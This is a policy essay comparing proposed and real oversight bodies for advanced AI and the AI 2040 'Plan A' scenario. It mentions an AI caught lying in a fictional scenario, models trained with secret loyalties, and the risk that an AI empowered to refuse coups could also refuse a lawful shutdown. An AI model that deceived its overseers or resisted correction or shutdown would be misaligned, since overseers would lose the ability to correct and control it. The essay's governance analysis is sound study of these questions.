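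The AI safety blogger Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that letting a supermajority of shareholders change Anthropic's trust might leave it powerless, because the company hadn't disclosed how large the supermajority had to be or who held the votes. His objection is strongest in a crisis. If the trustees' directors wanted to stop using a very profitable model because they suspected it of plotting, the shareholders could lose an enormous amount of money. On the other hand, a trust that nobody could change would give a few unelected people permanent influence over a powerful company. The supermajority rule guards against trustees who turn out to be foolish or corrupt.

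A more general criticism comes from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 and who both lost their seats when he came back. They wrote in the Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their experience is good evidence for this, although it comes from a single company and from the losing side of the dispute. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders to answer to and had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it still couldn't keep him out. The legal form of a body may therefore matter less than whether employees and investors would accept its decisions.

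A formal right to approve releases also helps only if people ask for approval. Microsoft and OpenAI used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to clear new models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to control the pace of AI development. He promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

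Embedded evaluators could make up for the main weakness of a committee that sees models only just before release, because they could watch a model during training and while the company's own researchers use it. They could also notice if managers ignored a warning. The outside researchers who help catch Agent-4 lying in AI 2027 might have caught it sooner if they had been at OpenBrain from the start.

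Evaluators don't vote, appoint anyone or give orders, so only some of the eight questions apply to them, and the answers will depend on their contracts. The most important term is probably who can end their access. If the company can do so whenever it likes, an evaluator has to consider whether a harsh report will be the last one. The next most important term is who they can report to. An evaluator who can report only to the company's managers adds expertise but not much accountability, while one who can go to the board, a regulator or the press could set off a reaction like the one to the leaked memo in AI 2027.

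The accord's external auditors and these evaluators could be the same people. But an auditor can do the job by visiting occasionally and checking whether the company's controls work as the company intended. That check doesn't cover the case in which the controls work but the company's leaders intend something terrible. An evaluator who was present every day would be more likely to notice this, if the contract covered how the leaders themselves use the model.

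### Forethought's design for a joint project

Unlike these bodies, the one proposed in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would command a superintelligence. A group of democratic countries would jointly build AGI, which the paper defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project is called "Intelsat for AGI" after its model, Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

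The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would pay one or more existing companies to develop AGI, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train AI above a certain size outside the project without permission. China could join, but not as a founding member.

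The note defends this monopoly by arguing that a project without close competitors could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment, which OpenBrain can't do because DeepCent is close behind. It also argues that a coalition should be less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, since each member has reason to fear the others and will demand checks. This resembles the hope in AI 2027 that a divided committee will not let any side have the AIs to itself.

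The effectiveness of the checks depends on voting power, which each country holds in proportion to its share in the project. The United States gets 52%, the eight other founders get 15% between them, and countries in good standing get 10%. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares carry no votes. Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone.

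In the note's main text, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five others, and any four could block it. But the draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out the second condition and asks only for two-thirds of the votes. Then a lot depends on which shares count:

| Shares that count as votes | US share of votes | Enough for two-thirds alone? |
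| --- | --- | --- |
| All shares, with countries buying the whole 23% | 52% | No |
| All except the 23%, which companies buy | 68% | Yes |
| Only the founding members' shares | 78% | Yes |

The third row applies if countries that haven't joined can't vote with the 10% set aside for them, which is unclear from the note. The United States gets exactly 52% only if countries buy everything on offer. The author presumably intended 52% to be a fixed share of the votes, and a treaty could easily make it one. But as drafted, companies could give the United States sole control of major decisions just by buying shares that have no votes. The condition about founding members would prevent this, so it shouldn't appear only in a summary.

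The list of major decisions is fairly good. It includes the limits on what goes into the AI's Spec, and the note suggests that these should stop the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. It also includes deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. But it doesn't include giving orders to an AI that the project already uses. If that counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could use the project's AI for its own purposes without changing the agreed Spec. The fictional committee's rules have the same weakness.

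Two physical controls partly make up for this. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. If each leader could act alone, New Zealand's prime minister could shut down a data centre in Texas. The weights would also, "if technically feasible", be split into encrypted pieces, one for each founder, and two-thirds of the founders would be needed to decrypt them.

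These controls are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. They seem better suited to this than votes, because a country that has decided to break the treaty will ignore a vote. But the kill switches would need to keep working after American soldiers had surrounded the building, and the encryption protects the weights only until the project unlocks them to run the model. If nine governments can use a switch, hackers could also trigger it by breaching any one of them. That risk is probably worth taking, because an unnecessary shutdown would do much less harm than the theft of a superintelligence.

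The author describes the note as work in progress, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and admits that such a small group of countries is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. The author defends the arrangement on the grounds that the realistic alternative may be the United States making every decision alone. The author's main worries are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and that power would be more concentrated than under well-regulated private companies.

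That last worry deserves more weight than the note gives it. If nobody outside the project may train comparable AI, people who distrust the project have nowhere else to go for help. Buterin raised this objection to a single dominant project. A project with nine governments is much better than one with a President and some executives, but one of those governments holds a majority of the votes.

The treaty would at least be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The real Intelsat offers some encouragement, because the United States gave up control of an important technology on a schedule, without being forced to. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, countries' votes depended on how much they used the system, and COMSAT, a private company that the US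 government had set up, managed it for the first 15 years. The United States had a majority of the votes under the interim agreement of 1964, but the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member at 40%.

Unlike satellites, a superintelligence could help the United States resist a reduction in its votes. In AI 2027, the committee's members have probably settled who holds power within a year of getting a superintelligence. Five years would be far too long if events moved at anything like that speed.

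### The answers side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the information isn't in the body's published terms or, for the Super Intelligence Force, in press accounts of its charter. The first row gives each body's main power.

| | Board committees under the accord | Super Intelligence Force | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | Intelsat for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
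| Main power | Oversee a company's controls | Advise the President | Block a release | Choose directors | Command the AI |
| Legal basis | Voluntary accord | President's announcement and a charter | Committee of a nonprofit's board, on terms agreed with two states | Trust agreement and special shares | Draft treaty |
| Who appoints members? | Not stated | The President named the chair; otherwise not stated | The nonprofit's board | The trustees | Each country with over 1% of the investment |
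| Who can remove them? | Not stated | Not stated | The nonprofit's board | Not stated, but shareholders can change the trust | Not stated |
| Voting rule | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Trustees vote; threshold not stated | Majority, or two-thirds for major decisions |
| Who may change the Spec? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Two-thirds majority sets its limits |
| Who sees the logs? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
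| Whom outside must it tell? | Not stated | Not stated | Two attorneys general, about major changes in governance | Not stated | Not stated |
| When does it end? | Not stated | Not stated; report due after 120 days | Not stated | Not stated; trustees serve one-year terms | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |

Some of the blanks are harmless. An advisory group doesn't really need a voting rule, and ordinary company law already lets shareholders elect and remove directors. Other blanks would matter a great deal if the body had to deal with a superintelligence.

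### Nobody checks how the leaders use the AI

The row on logs is the only one that is blank for every real body. The fictional committee does better here, because its members can read each other's conversations with the AI. Real oversight bodies mostly look for models that misbehave or customers who misuse them. They do much less to detect a chief executive who asks an obedient model for help with something he shouldn't be doing.

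That was a sensible priority when models were weak, because a chief executive could do little harm with a mediocre chatbot. It makes less sense as the models improve, and the gap would be easy to close now. A company's external auditor could check whether any employee can use a version of the model without the usual safeguards, who approved that access and how the employee used it. Executives might object that this would expose trade secrets, but the auditor will see many of those anyway.

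Control of the Spec has nearly the same gap. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the documents that describe how their models should behave, which is better than OpenBrain's secrecy. But they can change these documents without outside approval, and they could train models for their own use on different instructions. Forethought's two-thirds rule is the only provision in the table that would stop a leader from rewriting the chain of command, and it has not been put into practice.

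### Overseers can lose their jobs to the people they oversee

The President can dismiss most of the officials on the Super Intelligence Force. Companies hire the auditors who check them. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes in Meta, so he can replace the directors on the independent committee that is supposed to oversee its AI. Altman sits on the board of the foundation that OpenAI's safety committee belongs to, though he has only one vote there.

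A company's board may also have trouble standing up to the government. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly. The dispute was unrelated to the accord, but Huang is a signatory, and the accord relies on company boards as the final layer of control. AI 2027, in which the White House fails to replace OpenBrain's chief executive, may therefore underestimate a President's potential influence over who runs a company.

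Anthropic's trust is the main exception, because its trustees choose their own successors and don't depend on the chief executive. But hardly anybody can hold them to account. Courts and central banks deal with this by having elected politicians appoint people for long terms and making it hard to remove them early. None of the real bodies in the table works that way. Congress could create one that did, with members from both parties serving staggered terms, but it would need the President's signature or those two-thirds majorities.

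### The public may not hear about it

Most of these bodies report to a board or the President. Only OpenAI's committee has a formal link to independent officials, the attorneys general, who are entitled to hear about changes in governance but not about every dangerous model.

The White House has said just as little about its own reviews of AI models. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before their release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials finished the framework by 1 August. Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework* then reported that the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the framework, and that the leading companies hadn't seen the details before a meeting about it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH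 AI Framework* (2026) asked for publication so that Congress could use the framework when writing laws, and argued that the public has to be able to oversee a government that oversees AI.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same. But the names of the people who decide, their voting rule and the number of serious incidents wouldn't help a hacker much. In AI 2027, a law requiring the committee to publish its members' names would have stopped the Vice President from hiding who sits on it.

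States have gone a bit further than the federal government. A California law, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. They also have to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is one of the few rules anywhere that would have applied to Agent-4 before OpenBrain released it. The law might not survive, though, because a new Justice Department task force has taken over the work of one that the Attorney General set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

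## AI 2040: spreading control among companies and countries

Most of these bodies would supervise whoever has the most powerful AI. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which invented the Oversight Committee, proposed a way to stop any company or country from getting far enough ahead to need such supervision. The proposal is the project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, which is subtitled "Plan A" and is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to a forum thread on *AI 2040*, its six authors are Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean, who also wrote AI 2027, plus Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt.

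In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing but is not an author this time, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders make only good decisions in the scenario, while everyone else acts in their own interest and tries to thwart the United States when that benefits them. The scenario can therefore show what good decisions might achieve, but it is not evidence that leaders will make them.

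The deal starts with the United States and China and later includes every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country, rather than a global regulator, regulates its own companies, and the other countries can check what those companies do. In the podcast episode that Rodriguez and Cox introduced, Kokotajlo gave the plan's four principles: buy time, publish AI research, diffuse AI broadly, and make the progress reversible.

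### Buying time

Neither government will slow down if it suspects the other of racing in secret, so they begin by finding the AI chips. Only a few companies design or make these chips, and inspectors can check that new ones go to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in data centres that are too big to hide easily, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.

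Both governments limit how capable AIs can be and raise the limit at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of copies of these AIs then work on alignment, in data centres with network connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself elsewhere.

The ceiling removes most of the advantage of a short lead. In AI 2027, a company one month behind OpenBrain would be badly outclassed by September 2027. Under Plan A, the leader has to stop at the ceiling, so a company one year behind catches up a year later.

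Alexander gives several reasons for not going even slower. Treaties break down. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms will let people train dangerous AIs on hardware that is too small to find. A longer wait also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented.

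### Publishing the research

Companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo says this would improve safety research and expose unsafe practices, and he also wants it to prevent abuses of power. He argues that if a company has an army of AIs, people deserve to know exactly what values it is putting into them.

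Publishing research is the plan's main protection against secret loyalties. A chief executive who wanted the next model to obey him would have to train it in a process that competitors, foreign governments and academics could study. Under the Oversight Committee, only the members and their staff could look for secret loyalties. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls publication the "beating heart" of the plan, because governments decide what to regulate based on what they see in each other's research.

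Publication helps only if the papers are complete and somebody reads them carefully. One reader of the plan imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about training data meant to make its AI smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter, but the paper is too vague for them to reproduce the work. Their warning reaches the American regulator along with complaints about biased models, persuasive models and a data centre harming fish. The regulator could overlook a secret loyalty in the same way. Auditors at the data centres could help by comparing the published method with what the chips ran.

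### Diffusing AI broadly

Kokotajlo opposes both a monopoly on advanced AI and an oligopoly, in which a few chief executives or a president control all the expert-level AIs. He thinks it would be much better if AI companies automated everyone else's jobs first and their own last. Spreading control mostly follows from the first two principles, because companies that can read the leader's research and aren't facing an intelligence explosion will tend to catch up.

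In the scenario, several companies in several countries have AIs at the ceiling by 2036. Kokotajlo compares them to packaged food, with an ingredient label on each product and many similar products to choose from. This largely answers Buterin's objection that people need good AI of their own to defend themselves. Under Plan A, an opposition candidate who suspected one model of bias could ask another company's AI, or one from another country.

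Some of this could begin without China. The project's list of earlier policies includes limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell. Another idea is to limit how companies use their computing power, for example by reserving 80% for customers and 20% for research.

But having more companies at the frontier doesn't necessarily spread power within a country. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that China's Communist Party sees AI as a way to strengthen the state. Chinese companies that catch up would balance American ones, but Chinese citizens would gain no influence over their government and might lose some.

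### Making it reversible

The first three principles create a problem, because the world keeps building data centres while AI capabilities stay at the ceiling. Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed after some years, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped, so the race would go much faster.

If the deal breaks down, his solution is to destroy the data centres built since it was made, which the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China can each destroy the other's new computing power, but each would lose its own. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads the whole plan as a claim that AI needs a treaty on computing power instead of voluntary promises by companies. The deal carries an enormous penalty, unlike the White House accord of September 2026, which has none.

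The penalty may become too large to use. If computing power doubled every year from 2030, data centres built since the deal would hold about 98% of it by 2036. By then, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone gets a "citizen's dividend" that rises with computing power, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A President who destroyed the data centres would wipe out nearly all of that income, along with the AIs doing most of the work. He might prefer to tolerate a fairly serious violation, and China's leaders could guess that he would.

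Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, calls the extra computing power "dry tinder", according to the project's *Additional research for Plan A*, because companies could quickly switch it to building superintelligence if regulation failed. The project is interested in a version of the plan that would mainly limit computing power instead of algorithms. This would leave less extra computing power and be easier to enforce.

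### A committee of two

The plan has no Oversight Committee, but somebody still has to make the large decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What could stop them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban a way of training AIs | Governments, according to their bargaining power | A refusal by the United States or China |
| Raise the ceiling | The United States and China | Either one holding back |
| Choose an AI's values | At first the company that trains it, under its country's rules | Objections from people who read the published research |
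| Destroy the new data centres | The United States or China | Fear of losing its own |
| Trust AIs with the final say | Governments, once they are very certain of alignment | Presumably, any major government that has doubts |
| Build superintelligence | The aligned AIs | The AIs' own judgement that they need more time |

In AI 2040, two people still decide the most important questions, the American President and the leader of China. They form a smaller group than the Oversight Committee. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical blog post, quotes the scenario's account of a dispute over one training practice. The two leaders bargain, threaten and yell until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban, provided the United States accepts it too. More generally, countries ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting"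 observers, who get data centres, access to AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

These two leaders are less dangerous than the fictional committee in that they have no superintelligence to command until 2040, and their decisions mostly limit what AIs can do. Neither needs to trust the other, and each can see what the other's companies are building. But they could still agree on something that suits them both and harms everyone else.

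The deal also barely covers who controls AI within the United States. The AI Futures Project is "especially uncertain" about this part and considers it further outside its expertise. A reader of the project's announcement asks why a government that thinks AI companies are too powerful wouldn't take them over, and cites the Defense Production Act. That law doesn't clearly allow a takeover, but Plan A would make one easier in practice, because the government would know where nearly all the chips were and would already have inspectors in the buildings. An Oversight Committee could then form much as it does in AI 2027, although it would have no US lead over China to exploit.

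### Who controls superintelligence in 2040

Towards the end of the 2030s, people debate what values the AIs should have. The AIs might obey government orders, follow the general will of humanity, or search for moral truth themselves. Alexander expects each country either to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then bargain with each other to settle conflicts.

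Around 2040, once experts are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but the AIs have the final say over the most dangerous powers. If a leader attempts a coup or orders a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Soon afterwards, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion, and the resulting superintelligences consult governments as they plan humanity's future.

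No small group of people commands the superintelligence when it arrives, because people have given up the ability to make it do certain things. In AI 2027, the committee eventually has to surrender its power or use it against democracy, and this arrangement is meant to remove the second option in advance. The drawback is that a mistake about alignment in 2040 might be impossible to correct, since an AI that could refuse an illegal order to seize power could also refuse a lawful order to shut down. The people who decided in the late 2030s which orders the AI would treat as coups would have a lot of lasting influence.

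### The odds

Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. The chance that it also keeps power widely spread is presumably lower, since a permanent but comfortable oligarchy might not count as a total catastrophe. Kokotajlo said that, overall, he doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time.

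The schedule has become harder to meet since July. In the scenario, the slowdown starts about a year before an automated coder arrives, and the project warns that secret projects become much more worrying if the slowdown starts later. In November, the group said it expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. An automated coder should come before that, so the slowdown would have to start by the end of 2026. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take another one to two years to get ready. The first agreement would therefore have to be crude, with much less certainty about who was cheating.

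### Whether the treaty would itself concentrate power

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is incomplete because it has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying computing power but no procedure for settling disagreements before anyone destroys anything. The blogger doubts that either country would put its economy at the mercy of its main rival on those terms, and asks whether the plan would lead to regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

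Nuclear deterrence is also an imperfect comparison because radar can detect a missile launch, while experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The blogger adds that a country could attack the other's data centres for reasons unrelated to that danger. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, for example, destroying everyone's chips might leave China ahead.

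Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose. He would welcome a better design for international decisions and thinks that even a loosely organised deal would improve on the status quo. Even if he is right, that doesn't answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign. The proposed Intelsat for AGI at least has voting shares that a country could examine before joining. But China is unlikely to accept that project's American majority, and the blogger suspects that any procedure acceptable to either the United States or China would be unacceptable to the other.

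Another reader argues more generally that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a nearly identical version in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves. The reader expects them to choose that version because they would always prefer it. On this view, only "Plan S", a long shutdown of AI development, avoids the problem. Kokotajlo answers that concentration comes in degrees, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, is much better than one dictator.

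If the reader's argument means that safeguards never last, it goes too far. Any government could ignore its courts, but some obey them because officials disagree with each other and expect to lose office one day. The argument is stronger for safeguards that neither the United States nor China has a strong reason to protect. The United States will object if China hides chips, because hidden chips threaten the United States, but it has much less reason to object if China reads its own citizens' conversations with AIs.

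Privacy is the most obvious safeguard that both governments might drop. The plan lets officials read what passes through the data centres, and it bans new advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid the monitoring by running a good AI at home. Some customers would get a guarantee that nobody keeps their conversations. According to the blogger, the plan limits this guarantee to computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee covers the equivalent of up to 100 million chips, and up to 100 billion have no guarantee. If the world reached all three limits, about one millionth of its AI computing would be fully private.

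Politicians would plan their campaigns with AI, so a government that could read its opponents' AI conversations would have an advantage over them. Even the Oversight Committee's members don't have this advantage over each other, because their access to each other's conversations is mutual.

Several people made the related charge that the plan is a "global panopticon". Alexander responds in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, defending the chip rules as a way to make sure neither country can cheat. But the blogger's objection is to reading what people do with the chips, which is much more intrusive than knowing where the chips are. Kokotajlo partly concedes this point. He says that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, but that the plan would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with much more private computing. If so, the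 project could improve the plan by making both changes.

### Whether small projects could still build superintelligence

The plan depends on nobody building superintelligence in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

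A reader objected that the project's median estimate, about 1.5 million H100 chips, might be enough to run more than a million simulated human brains. The project answered that the estimate doesn't allow for later detection. It added that secret projects will get new algorithms but not new chips, so the plan expands legal computing power while restraining progress in algorithms. If legal computing power doubled every year, a hidden 1% would shrink to about 0.02% in six years. That would help if the two sides fought with similar AIs, but less so if the secret project crossed the ceiling while everyone else stayed below it.

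Other commenters worry more about small groups of researchers than about China. They expect that if researchers can share ideas freely, someone will publish an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. They want penalties for spreading such knowledge. Defenders of the plan reply that companies have less reason to search for new algorithms if they must publish them at once, and that most algorithmic advances work only with a lot of computing power. The critics point out that Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that companies have built on openly shared ideas for years.

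The critics have found that the plan's principle of making research public conflicts with its principle of keeping progress reversible, because governments can destroy a data centre but can't unpublish an algorithm. Plan A accepts a greater risk that outsiders will misuse published research in order to reduce the risk that a chief executive will misuse secret research.

A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi, doubts that the pause could work even in licensed data centres. He expects that millions of AIs doing research as well as top human experts would lead to superintelligence within a few years. Alexander would presumably answer that the AIs work under constant watch and that no company is allowed to train the resulting system. But human monitors would have to recognise a dangerous discovery among the work of millions of expert-level AIs, which the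 fictional committee was already unable to do.

### The charge of selective optimism

One of the plan's most thorough critics was a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project, which paid him to write up his remaining disagreements but did not review them before he published. His main complaint is that readers of an optimistic forecast can't tell whether the authors included something because they want it or because they consider it the best they can realistically get.

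His main example is the handover to AIs. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the AIs take over in 2040. He thinks ordinary people couldn't understand and consent to this so quickly, and that regulators coordinating across countries would in practice decide for them. He advised removing every date after the deal. Alexander says the timing of the intelligence explosion is just for narrative flow, and that if the AIs want until 2100 to be sure, they should have it. The plan also lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But the title still contains a date, and Alexander argues that a deal is unlikely to last fifty years.

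The consultant also thinks the scenario exaggerates the race with China. He expects both governments to become cautious once AI disrupts their own politics, and warns that a deal imposed from the top could help leaders consolidate power at home. He would base the deal on domestic regulation. By late July, Kokotajlo had come to favour a similar approach, in which the United States regulates first and then invites China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

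Friedman doubts that China would join the consortium in any case. He argues that its leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI from a consortium that exposes their research. He also thinks China might expect to catch up without a deal. The AI Futures Project says the side that is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States might become more interested in one if China caught up.

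The scenario's optimism about institutions matters most for the concentration of power. Its governments make one wise decision after another, although weighting votes by clout doesn't make wise decisions likely. Zvi predicts that most people will remember only a few points from the plan: slow down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy it, and expect rapid change anyway. Spreading control among more companies and countries isn't one of these points, so a government could adopt them all and still leave very few people in control of AI.

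### Those who reject the premise

Accelerationists want AI to progress as fast as possible. Alexander expects the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen to object to a slowdown, and replies that even with one, progress under Plan A would be faster than they imagine it would be without one. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments later limit growth to one doubling a year. The consultant doubts that even most accelerationists want five centuries of scientific progress in five years.

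This reply works only for people who think explosive growth is possible. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3% a year. The consultant also expects AI's power to rise more slowly. He notes that AI's test results have been far more impressive than its effects on the world, and thinks that in ten to twenty years control over AI might matter about as much as control over an army does today. Kokotajlo answers that his forecasts have been fairly accurate, that AI revenue has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, and that speeding up AI research is a real-world effect, probably the most important one.

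The policy writer Séb Krier objects instead that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says the exact opposite. Krier and the blogger who complains about missing decision procedures may both have a point, because the plan commits countries to a physical system of inspections and data centres but leaves open how they will use it.

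That combination would be a problem if superintelligence turned out to be decades away. Alexander admits that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and none of this would matter much. But governments would still have the equipment to read most of what people ask their AIs, and might not want to give it up.
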